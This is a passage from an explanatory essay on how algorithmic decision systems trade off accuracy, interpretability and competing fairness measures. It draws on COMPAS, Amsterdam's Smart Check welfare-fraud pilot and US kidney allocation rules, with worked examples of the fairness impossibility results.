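| Mortgage | 73% | 46% | 75% |
| Job application | 76% | 44% | 68% |
| Insurance premium | 49% | 48% | 78% |

Participants preferred human decisions in every scenario except insurance, where there was no significant difference. They thought that people could consider more than the numbers, for instance that a young adult or an immigrant had not yet built a credit history. They did not think people were unbiased, and many valued automated systems for being fast and unemotional. Bosri and colleagues did not test explanation as one of the competing values, but some participants raised it. One wrote that it is "difficult to understand why a particular risk assessment was given", which makes an unfair decision harder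 to appeal.

Priorities also changed with the context. Bosri and colleagues asked participants to choose between fairness and privacy, which here meant protection against someone discovering whose data had trained the system. Most chose fairness for prison sentences (63%) and jobs (76%), but 60% chose privacy for mortgages. When the choice was between fairness and protection from tampering, most chose protection in every scenario except jobs, where opinion was almost evenly divided.

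Context mattered in both the survey and the juries, but the results differed for criminal justice. The jurors cared least about accuracy there, while the survey participants put accuracy ahead of fairness most often when the decision was about prison. This may be because the jurors were weighing accuracy against explanation rather than fairness. Jurors wanted explanations partly to prove that a decision was unbiased, and Bosri and colleagues found that many survey participants regarded an unfair decision as inaccurate. People who think this way may choose "accuracy" because they expect it to include fairness.

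Bosri and colleagues also forced people to make trade-offs. After a pilot, they removed the "no preference" option, and every answer that reduced bias also reduced accuracy, although the property tax valuations showed that bias can be reduced without losing accuracy. The survey therefore measures what people would give up if they had to, after about 15 minutes of thought instead of five days.

### Why a simple model may do as well

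Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the assumption behind the juries' question. She argues that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict, particularly for structured data, that is, tables in which each column has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared.

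Her best-known example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and produced a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It consists of the following rules, applied in order:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
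- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two models had similar rates of both kinds of error. CORELS finds its rules by looking for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy that the designer would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the share of mistakes on the training data by at least one percentage point.

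A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three answers.

Matching COMPAS does not make these rules good enough to decide whether someone goes to prison. They predict that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, which many people would consider unjust. But a defence lawyer can see this immediately and object to it, which is much harder to do with a secret formula.

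Rudin also gives a general reason to expect good simple models to exist. Her argument uses what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model that predicts a given dataset nearly as well as the best one. Suppose the best opaque model is wrong about 20% of people, and the set includes any model that is wrong about no more than 21%. If researchers test the models on 1,000 people, chance alone gives each measured error rate a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so they often can't tell which model is better. Many quite different models may therefore belong to the set. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model that people can understand.

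Rudin presents this as likely rather than certain. Her main evidence is that very different algorithms often get similar scores on the same data. Her argument gives organisations a good reason to look for a simple model, but doesn't guarantee that they will find one. On some problems, only a few complicated models may predict well, and even when the set of accurate models contains a simple one, finding it can take a great deal of computing and expertise.

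A common alternative is to keep the opaque model and build a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that the second model can't be completely faithful to the first, since otherwise it could replace it. If the second model matches the original 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and a patient can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

She suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid organisations to deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. The other, weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it makes organisations check whether an interpretable model could be as accurate without assuming that one exists. But a company that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to work hard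 on making the alternatives accurate.

### Where a gap remains

Later comparisons mostly support Rudin on structured data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) studied a new generation of additive models. These calculate a separate contribution for each fact, such as age or blood pressure, which a user can see on a graph, and then add the contributions up. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

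Interpretable models are still sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than interpretable models, but by a limited amount. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three opaque and three interpretable models on seven datasets. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the cases it should and raises fewer false alarms. On six datasets, the best interpretable model came within 0.02 of the best opaque one or slightly beat it. On the seventh, the opaque model scored 0.94 and the interpretable one 0.88.

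The same results show that research can shrink the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. On one dataset, an ordinary decision tree scored 0.45, against 0.64 for the best opaque model. XNNTab, a new kind of interpretable neural network, scored 0.63. A jury shown only the decision tree as the interpretable option would have faced what seemed a severe trade-off, which XNNTab almost removed. However, XNNTab's designers ran this test themselves, and Billa and colleagues warn that people who introduce a model can unintentionally favour it when they compare it with others.

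Billa and colleagues' own study covers 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets. It included no opaque models, so it can't measure the accuracy gap between opaque and interpretable models. Methods designed to produce especially simple models took much longer to train. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably the best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little indication of which method to choose. An organisation that tries one interpretable model and finds it inaccurate has therefore learned little about whether another would be accurate.

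People may not be able to understand some of the models that researchers call interpretable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that some additive models produce graphs so irregular that a practitioner can't check them against what is known about the subject. Koike's simpler version performed about as well as standard additive models on six datasets and came close to more complex ones that also take account of pairs of facts. But its accuracy still depended on how many graphs a person was prepared to inspect. So even among interpretable models there can be a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding, though it may be mild.

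The case for opaque models is stronger for images and text. Deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), while additive models and decision trees compete well on tabular data. Rudin describes image networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow species. These were roughly as accurate as the networks researchers built them from. A stroke on a brain scan may be harder to describe by comparison with typical examples.

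None of these comparisons includes a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. No simple model can replace one, because a list of rules can't summarise a patient's notes or answer questions about a court file. Researchers instead try to understand large language models after training them. Buijsman cites work at the AI company Anthropic that isolates the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviour. Changing those parts changes the output, but not always in the intended way. A chatbot can also write out reasons for its answer, but Rudin's objection seems to apply here too, since those reasons may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. For now, people making medical or legal decisions have to choose in practice between using such a model and having an explanation they can rely on.

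### An accurate system can still produce bad decisions

Some philosophers think opacity matters little if a system is reliable enough. Alex London, for example, argues that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and that preferring a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would harm patients. Most of the jurors reasoned similarly about the stroke and kidney cases.

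Buijsman replies that people can make inaccurate decisions even with an accurate system. In high-stakes settings a person usually has the final say, and people are bad at judging when to follow a machine. In one experiment he cites, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people working without it (55.5%), because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed.

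People can also trust a system too much. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those who had an 85% accurate system did worse than those who had a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. The juries' ballot assumed that a patient would get the full benefit of system C's 95% accuracy, but these experiments suggest that the patient may not get it if a doctor makes the final diagnosis.

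It is less clear that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that in several studies the usual methods of explaining AI outputs barely improved people's decisions. He thinks the methods failed because they did not help people understand the systems any better, and he points to a few studies in which explanations designed for the task did reduce excessive trust. His account is plausible, but it makes the claim that explanations help harder to test, since someone can always say that a failed explanation was not a real one.

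His argument about correcting mistakes is more convincing. A person can accept the facts behind a decision and still object to how the decision-maker weighed them, but to do that they need to know the reasoning. An overall accuracy score doesn't help a defendant who believes the system is wrong about them. The people who run the system also need to know why it made a mistake so they can keep it from happening again.

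There would still be other reasons to explain decisions even if the outcomes were identical. Buijsman draws on philosophers who argue that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, to plan their lives around the rules that govern them, and to hold those with power over them to account. More accuracy can't make up for losing these abilities. For example, a prisoner who can't find out how to earn an earlier release would get little comfort from knowing that the system is right about 95% of prisoners.

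Buijsman does not conclude that hospitals should stop using opaque models. He proposes giving them jobs in which a person can still explain the final decision without referring to the model:

- A system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run. Doctors then diagnose the patient from the results.
- In a Swedish breast cancer screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, in place of two radiologists. If either found something suspicious, the patient went for further tests.
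- A health insurer's system automatically approves straightforward claims. Employees assess all the others without help from the system, so a person can explain every rejection.

These approaches partly avoid the jurors' choice, because the organisation benefits from an accurate, opaque model and still gives people reasons. But a patient can't find out why the sepsis system failed to suggest a particular test, and a person with an unusual claim may wait longer than others without learning why. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all these problems, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it, and only the arguments about autonomy and power remain.

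### What the public can settle

Public deliberation can show how much people value an explanation and what they want it for, but not how much requiring one would reduce accuracy. That depends on the data, the methods available and the effort put into finding a simple model. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that simple models in healthcare are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, and that in those cases there is no trade-off.

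If officials ask the public first, they can end up with a mandate for a sacrifice nobody needed to make. A hospital could cite the 33 votes for system C to justify buying an opaque system for matching kidneys. The supplier would then have little reason to build an interpretable one, even though matching relies largely on structured facts such as age and blood type, and interpretable models tend to do well with such data. A police force could cite the 15 votes for system A to justify a system that is wrong a quarter of the time, even if a more accurate one could also provide explanations. In both cases the jurors would appear to have approved a loss that came from the organisers' invented figures.

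The jurors' reasons are more useful than their votes because the reasons don't depend on the accuracy figures they were given. Jurors wanted a rejected applicant to learn what to improve and an offender to be able to challenge a biased judgement. Researchers can use these reasons to decide what kind of explanation to build, then measure how much it reduces accuracy. A jury could then vote using real accuracy figures, with waiting and human decisions as options.

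Some trade-offs would probably remain after this process. If the best interpretable model for reading brain scans missed a few more strokes in every thousand than the best opaque one, comparing more models could not settle whether the explanations were worth the injuries from those additional missed strokes.

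## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: measures of fairness that cannot all be met

Finding a better model can reduce many conflicts between values, and in property tax valuation it improved both accuracy and fairness. But some measures of fairness conflict no matter which model an organisation uses. Researchers proved this after a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a system that scores American defendants' risk of rearrest.

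The news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the system rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it rated black defendants as low risk about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

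ProPublica and Northpointe both had their figures right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the difference ProPublica objected to follows from the equality Northpointe defended, because the two groups had different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the property a model tries to predict. Here, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended.

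### How different base rates pull the measures apart

The argument needs three more quantities:

- The true positive rate is the share of people with the property whom the model flags.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who do not have the property.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the model flags anyway.

Northpointe wanted the false discovery rate to be equal across groups. ProPublica looked at the true and false positive rates.

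In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 40%, 400 people have the property and 600 don't. If the true positive rate is 50%, the model correctly flags 200 people. If the false discovery rate is 20%, those 200 are four-fifths of everyone it flags, so it also flags 50 people wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 50/600, or about 8%. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 60%, the same true positive and false discovery rates give 300 correct flags and 75 wrong ones. Only 400 people in this group lack the property, so the false positive rate is 75/400, or about 19%.

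The same steps work for any group:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate)] × true positive rate.

The first bracket depends on a group's base rate, not on the model. If two groups have different base rates, a model with the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate for both must have different false positive rates, unless it flags nobody wrongly. For the defendants in Broward County, the first bracket is 1.04 for black people and 0.64 for white people. A version of COMPAS that equalised the false discovery and true positive rates would therefore have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

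Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, means that in each group about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the property, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who lack the property also get the same average score in both groups.

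If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of people with the property and x the average score of people without it. Then

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and so x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the proof also applies to human decision-makers, because it does not depend on who or what produces the scores.

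### What Amsterdam set out to build

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for checking welfare applications is one of the best-documented cases of officials having to choose between measures of fairness. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019, as the Dutch public was learning that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and resigned over the scandal in 2021.

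In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for welfare and sends suspicious ones to an investigator. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, and payments may be late in the meantime. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did. One internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million each year.

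The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable additive model. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes a working method in which one employee then checks whether the flagged application deserves investigation, a second investigates it and a third makes the final decision.

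The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. This was a weakness because the model learned from the judgements of the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on, and the city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. The investigated cases were also very different from ordinary ones. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of them were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people.

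### The choice of a measure

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) sets out how its staff should pick a measure of fairness. It uses a decision tree from the University of Chicago. One question is whether being selected helps people or could hurt them. If it could hurt them, the main concern is people whom the model selects wrongly, and the tree offers three measures:

- the false positive share, which is the chance that any member of a group gets a wrongful flag
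- the false discovery rate, which is the chance that a flagged member of the group did nothing wrong
- the false positive rate, which is the chance that a member who did nothing wrong gets a flag.

The city chose the false positive share for Smart Check. Officials had considered how needless investigations affect people, and they wanted each group to bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

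The false positive share is a reasonable measure to choose for an intrusive investigation, but it is calculated over everyone in the group, including people whose applications do need investigating. A group in which few people have done nothing wrong can therefore have a low share even if the model wrongly flags most of those few. For example, if only 100 people in a group of 1,000 did nothing wrong and the model flags all 100, the share is 10%. The share is also 10% in another group of 1,000 if the model flags 100 of its 900 blameless people.

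The city also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other members of the public. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the council had three main objections. It thought that treating a person's age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and that the public had too little democratic control over such systems. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3%.

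The designers responded by dropping age and some other variables. They continued the project, and the council stopped taking part. The city therefore used the council's advice to improve the model but decided for itself whether to have one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved, because its members were afraid of another scandal. The council no longer exists. The City of Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) records that the mayor and aldermen proposed abolishing it in December 2023.

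Some evidence suggests that its members' doubts were typical of people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK, who chose between a slow human decision on benefits and a faster AI decision with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other people to accept the AI. Other people also overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when paid for accurate guesses. The surveys were about a different choice in different countries, but they suggest that officials should not rely on their own sense of what recipients would accept.

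### The first bias test

The city ran its first model in May 2022 on applications from the previous year. Investigators then checked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city tested its existing process as well, and found that caseworkers had the opposite biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

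Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later studied the results. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists sent it their code, and officials ran the code and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences between the figures deserve little weight. These are the published rates for the first model:

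| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken.

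Each group's base rate, the share of its applicants who needed investigating, follows from the last two rows. In the test data, the wrongly flagged Dutch applicants made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of those who did not need investigating. So about 53% of Dutch applicants did not need investigating (13.70/25.86), and the base rate was about 47%. The same calculation gives about 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

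Now suppose the city had made a flag equally reliable for both groups, with a false discovery rate of 36%, and had also caught half of the investigation-worthy cases in each. Their false positive rates would have to be:

- Dutch: [0.47 / 0.53] × [0.36 / 0.64] × 0.50 = 25%
- Non-Dutch: [0.60 / 0.40] × [0.36 / 0.64] × 0.50 = 42%.

A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still be far more likely to be flagged. The city's own measure, the false positive share, would also be unequal, because the model would wrongly flag about 13% of all Dutch applicants and 17% of all non-Dutch applicants. Equalising the false positive rates would not equalise the shares. If the rates were 30% for both groups, the shares would be 16% for Dutch applicants and 12% for non-Dutch applicants.

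These base rates describe how investigators judged the cases in the test data, and are weak evidence of how often Dutch and non-Dutch residents in general make mistakes on their forms. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the gap between 47% and 60% came from that harshness. The arithmetic would be the same, but equalising the measures would mean something different, because the model's errors would have been counted wrongly.

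### Reweighting and the live pilot

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. Suppose there are 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, and 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. If each of those 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 as 0.83, while the other Western cases count as 0.83 each and the other non-Western cases as 1.25, then the weighted share of cases worth investigating is 50% in both groups. The model is then less likely to treat facts associated with a foreign nationality as signs of error.

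On the test data, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also grew after the change. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still treat migrant women unfairly, and that each smaller group officials checked could contain another they had not checked.

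The city says the live pilot ran from April to August 2023, though Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, which the city had built it to reduce, and that it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

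The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to the summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produce fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. One reason may be that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications for comparison. The result then depends on which earlier period is the baseline. Neither account reports a gain as clear as the one in the internal tests.

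The city's caution about bias is easier to defend. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone. If it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, that would mean about 132 women and 108 men. A model that treated both sexes alike would still produce a gap at least that large by chance roughly one time in ten, so a pilot of this size could not settle whether the model was biased.

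### Which failures the proof explains

The proof explains why the city could not have met every measure at once. It doesn't explain why the pilot went wrong.

A better model can reduce every gap at the same time, so Lighthouse Reports claims more than the proof shows when it describes the conflict as a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Suppose a new model caught 90% of investigation-worthy cases in both groups and had a false positive rate of 10% in both. With base rates of 47% and 60%, the results would be as follows.

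| Measure | First model: Dutch / non-Dutch | More accurate model: Dutch / non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 35% / 53% | 48% / 58% |
| False discovery rate | 40% / 33% | 11% / 7% |
| False positive share | 14% / 18% | 5% / 4% |
| False positive rate | 26% / 44% | 10% / 10% |

The measures still cannot all be met, but every gap is smaller than before. In Amsterdam, reweighting narrowed one gap and widened another, but that was a result of using this method on these data, and the city could not have known it from the proof alone.

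The pilot went wrong because the model predicted poorly under new conditions. Investigations increased because the model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were investigation-worthy, but was then used on ordinary applications, where far fewer are. If 47% of applications are investigation-worthy, a model that catches half of them and wrongly flags 25% of the rest would be wrong in about 36% of its flags. If only 7% are, the same model would flag 35 people correctly out of every 1,000 and about 230 wrongly, so 87% of its flags would be wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application.

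The reversed bias is harder to explain. The difference between nationalities may have been smaller among the 2023 applicants, so that reweighting overcorrected for it. But the bias between men and women also reversed, and the team had not reweighted by gender. The mix of applicants may have changed, or some of the reversal may have been due to chance. In any of these cases, the model would have failed the city's measure of fairness even if no one had cared about any other.

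De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, which would have been a research-first approach. With more time, they could have gotten recent data, a better cutoff and a larger sample, but not a model that was equally fair by every measure. Somebody would still have had to defend the choice of one measure over the others.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the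 consulting firm Deloitte, but it doesn't know the exact total because existing staff did much of the work.

Stopping was easy to defend because the model had not delivered the efficiency meant to justify it, and continuing would have exposed applicants to investigations based on a system its own managers could not vouch for. However, no method can select people for investigation with certainty. The caseworkers who resumed the work had a measured bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, though the city did not treat it as one. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

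Politicians also had little say in what the model was for. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work by the city. In her view, the many tests and protocols had distracted from political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city followed the usual advice on responsible AI: it hired consultants, spoke to academics, audited the model and chose an explainable algorithm. The city could not learn from any of these steps how to weigh a wrongful investigation of one person against a missed error by another. Officials had answered part of that question, without a public vote, when they adopted the false positive share.

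### Replies to the proofs

Some researchers accept the proofs but think people draw too strong a conclusion from them. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out that organisations rarely need two rates to be exactly equal. Depending on the context, a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable. They show that if small gaps are allowed, many models can satisfy several measures at once, even when base rates differ moderately, and they found such models in experiments on five real datasets.

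Amsterdam's base rates allow this. The following invented rates satisfy the equation for base rates of 47% and 60%, with no gap larger than five points.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 35% | 30% |
| False discovery rate | 39% | 34% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 23% |
| False positive share | 11% | 9% |
| Share of applicants flagged | 27% | 27% |

The model with nearly equal rates would miss many more investigation-worthy cases than the first model, which caught about 44% of them among Dutch applicants and 59% among non-Dutch applicants. Bell and colleagues likewise found that coming close to equality on several measures is often easier when an organisation can act on only a few cases. The equation shows only that these rates can occur together. The city would still have had to find a model that achieved them and kept achieving them with new applicants.

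This is consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that even approximate versions of their conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their theorem describes what happens as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. It leaves room for gaps of a few points, and Bell and colleagues explore how much. People who insist on exact equality therefore face a true dilemma, but the conflict is often much milder if they accept small gaps. Somebody still has to decide how large a gap is tolerable. In the example above, for every thousand blameless applicants in each group, 30 more non-Dutch than Dutch applicants would be wrongly flagged.

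The philosopher Brian Hedden questions whether most of the measures are requirements of fairness at all. His 2021 argument uses people tossing coins, and here is a version with simple numbers. People in two rooms each have a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and a model predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. In room A, half the coins have a 90% chance and half have 10%. In room B, half have a 60% chance and half have 40%. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, but on average the model wrongly predicts heads for 10% of the people who toss tails in room A and 40% of those who do in room B.

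No model could predict better, and this one ignores which room a person is in, so it's hard to see how it treats anybody unfairly. Hedden concludes that a fair model can violate the measures based on error rates, even when base rates are equal. His example doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement, because a score of 60% means a 60% chance in either room. If he is right, the proofs show a conflict between one plausible requirement of fairness and several measures that fairness doesn't require, so there is no dilemma.

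*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck and three other researchers, who argue that different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A welfare model judges an applicant by what other people with similar records have done, unlike the label on a coin, which describes that coin. An applicant can therefore suffer for other people's mistakes, and fairness may after all require rules about how groups share that burden.

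This seems a good reply in Amsterdam's case. In Hedden's example, the model makes more errors in room B because the coins there are harder to predict, but a city's model may make more errors about one group because officials kept poorer records on it, or because caseworkers investigated it for bad reasons. Unequal error rates don't prove that a model is unfair, but they are a reason to look for such causes. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition called spanning, which is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its attractive properties and is compatible with equal error rates. A city that adopted it would have to accept that a score might not mean quite the same thing for every group.

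Green's reply in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) is the most useful for a city. Green accepts the mathematics but objects to judging fairness by the algorithm alone. Officials can also ask why the base rates differ and what happens to people a model flags. If they can reduce the difference or make being flagged less harmful, the conflict between the measures matters less.

Wrongful flags from Smart Check were so serious because flags led to investigations. A similar model could find applications that probably contain mistakes and prompt an employee to phone the applicant and help correct the form. The equation would still hold, and some groups would still get more unnecessary calls than others, but an unnecessary call harms a person far less than an unannounced home visit. De Zwart suggested the more radical change of building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to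 welfare but have not applied. The worst error would then be to miss someone in need, and the city would have to choose between a different set of fairness measures.

Amsterdam can make only some of these changes itself. A spokesperson told the journalists that the city had tried for years to trust applicants and to avoid punishing honest mistakes, but that the national welfare system requires municipalities to punish people.

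## Sharing out donated organs: public weighting of competing values

Amsterdam's officials chose a measure of fairness without a public vote. The people who set the rules for organ transplants in the United States have debated similar choices in public for decades and recorded the results as numbers. They have to choose because there are never enough organs. JD Supra's *GAO Recommends Reforms to Organ Transplantation Oversight* reports about 41,000 transplants from deceased donors in 2024, while more than 100,000 people were waiting.

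Suppose a pair of lungs becomes available that would suit either of two patients. One would gain about 12 years of life from them and can safely wait. The other will die within days without them but would probably gain only three years. A rule that saves the most years of life would choose the patient who can wait, and a rule that treats the sickest first would choose the one who is dying. A lottery would give both the same chance. This is close to a true dilemma because only one patient can receive these lungs, though more donors would ease the problem in future.

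A computer uses a scoring formula to rank the patients. These formulas mostly add up points rather than use machine learning, although some of the points come from statistical estimates of how long a patient will live. They matter here because people set numerical priorities through a public process, and a computer then applied them to every patient on the list. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

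### The kidney formula of 2014

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how patients, surgeons and data scientists rewrote the formula for allocating donated kidneys. Robinson, who studies how public bodies use algorithms, had summarised it earlier in Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The old rules often gave a kidney from a young donor to an older patient with few years left to live. They also gave kidneys from elderly donors to young patients, who then often needed another transplant. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that ran the matching system, began work on new rules in 2003.

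The early plan was to maximise the years of life gained, which is roughly

years gained = expected life with a transplant − expected life without one.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 35 more years with a new kidney and 15 without, while a 65-year-old would live 12 with one and 5 without. The younger patient gains 20 years and the older one 7, so a formula that ranks patients by years gained puts the younger one first. A 2008 proposal would have consistently favoured younger patients in this way. One person with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness, objected that the formula would penalise them for looking after themselves, because healthy habits had kept their kidneys working longer and they would be older when they needed a transplant.

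The planners published simulations of how their proposals would shift transplants between groups, so both sides could argue about the predicted effects. Their next proposal, "20/80", would have matched the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest with the 20% of patients likely to live longest. The other 80% of kidneys would have gone to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. This would have helped older patients, but the federal government argued that using age so explicitly violated the Age Discrimination Act.

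The compromise took effect in late 2014. It still matched the longest-lasting fifth of kidneys with the patients likely to live longest, but dropped age matching for the rest, which now go mainly to the patients who have waited longest. Patients whose antibodies rule out most donors get extra priority. Age still counts in the estimate of how long a patient will live, along with time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. The planners gave up some of the years of life their first proposal would have gained so that older patients would have better access to kidneys.

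Two of the intended effects appeared soon afterwards. Fewer kidneys from young donors went to much older patients, and patients with antibodies against nearly every donor received a much larger share of transplants.

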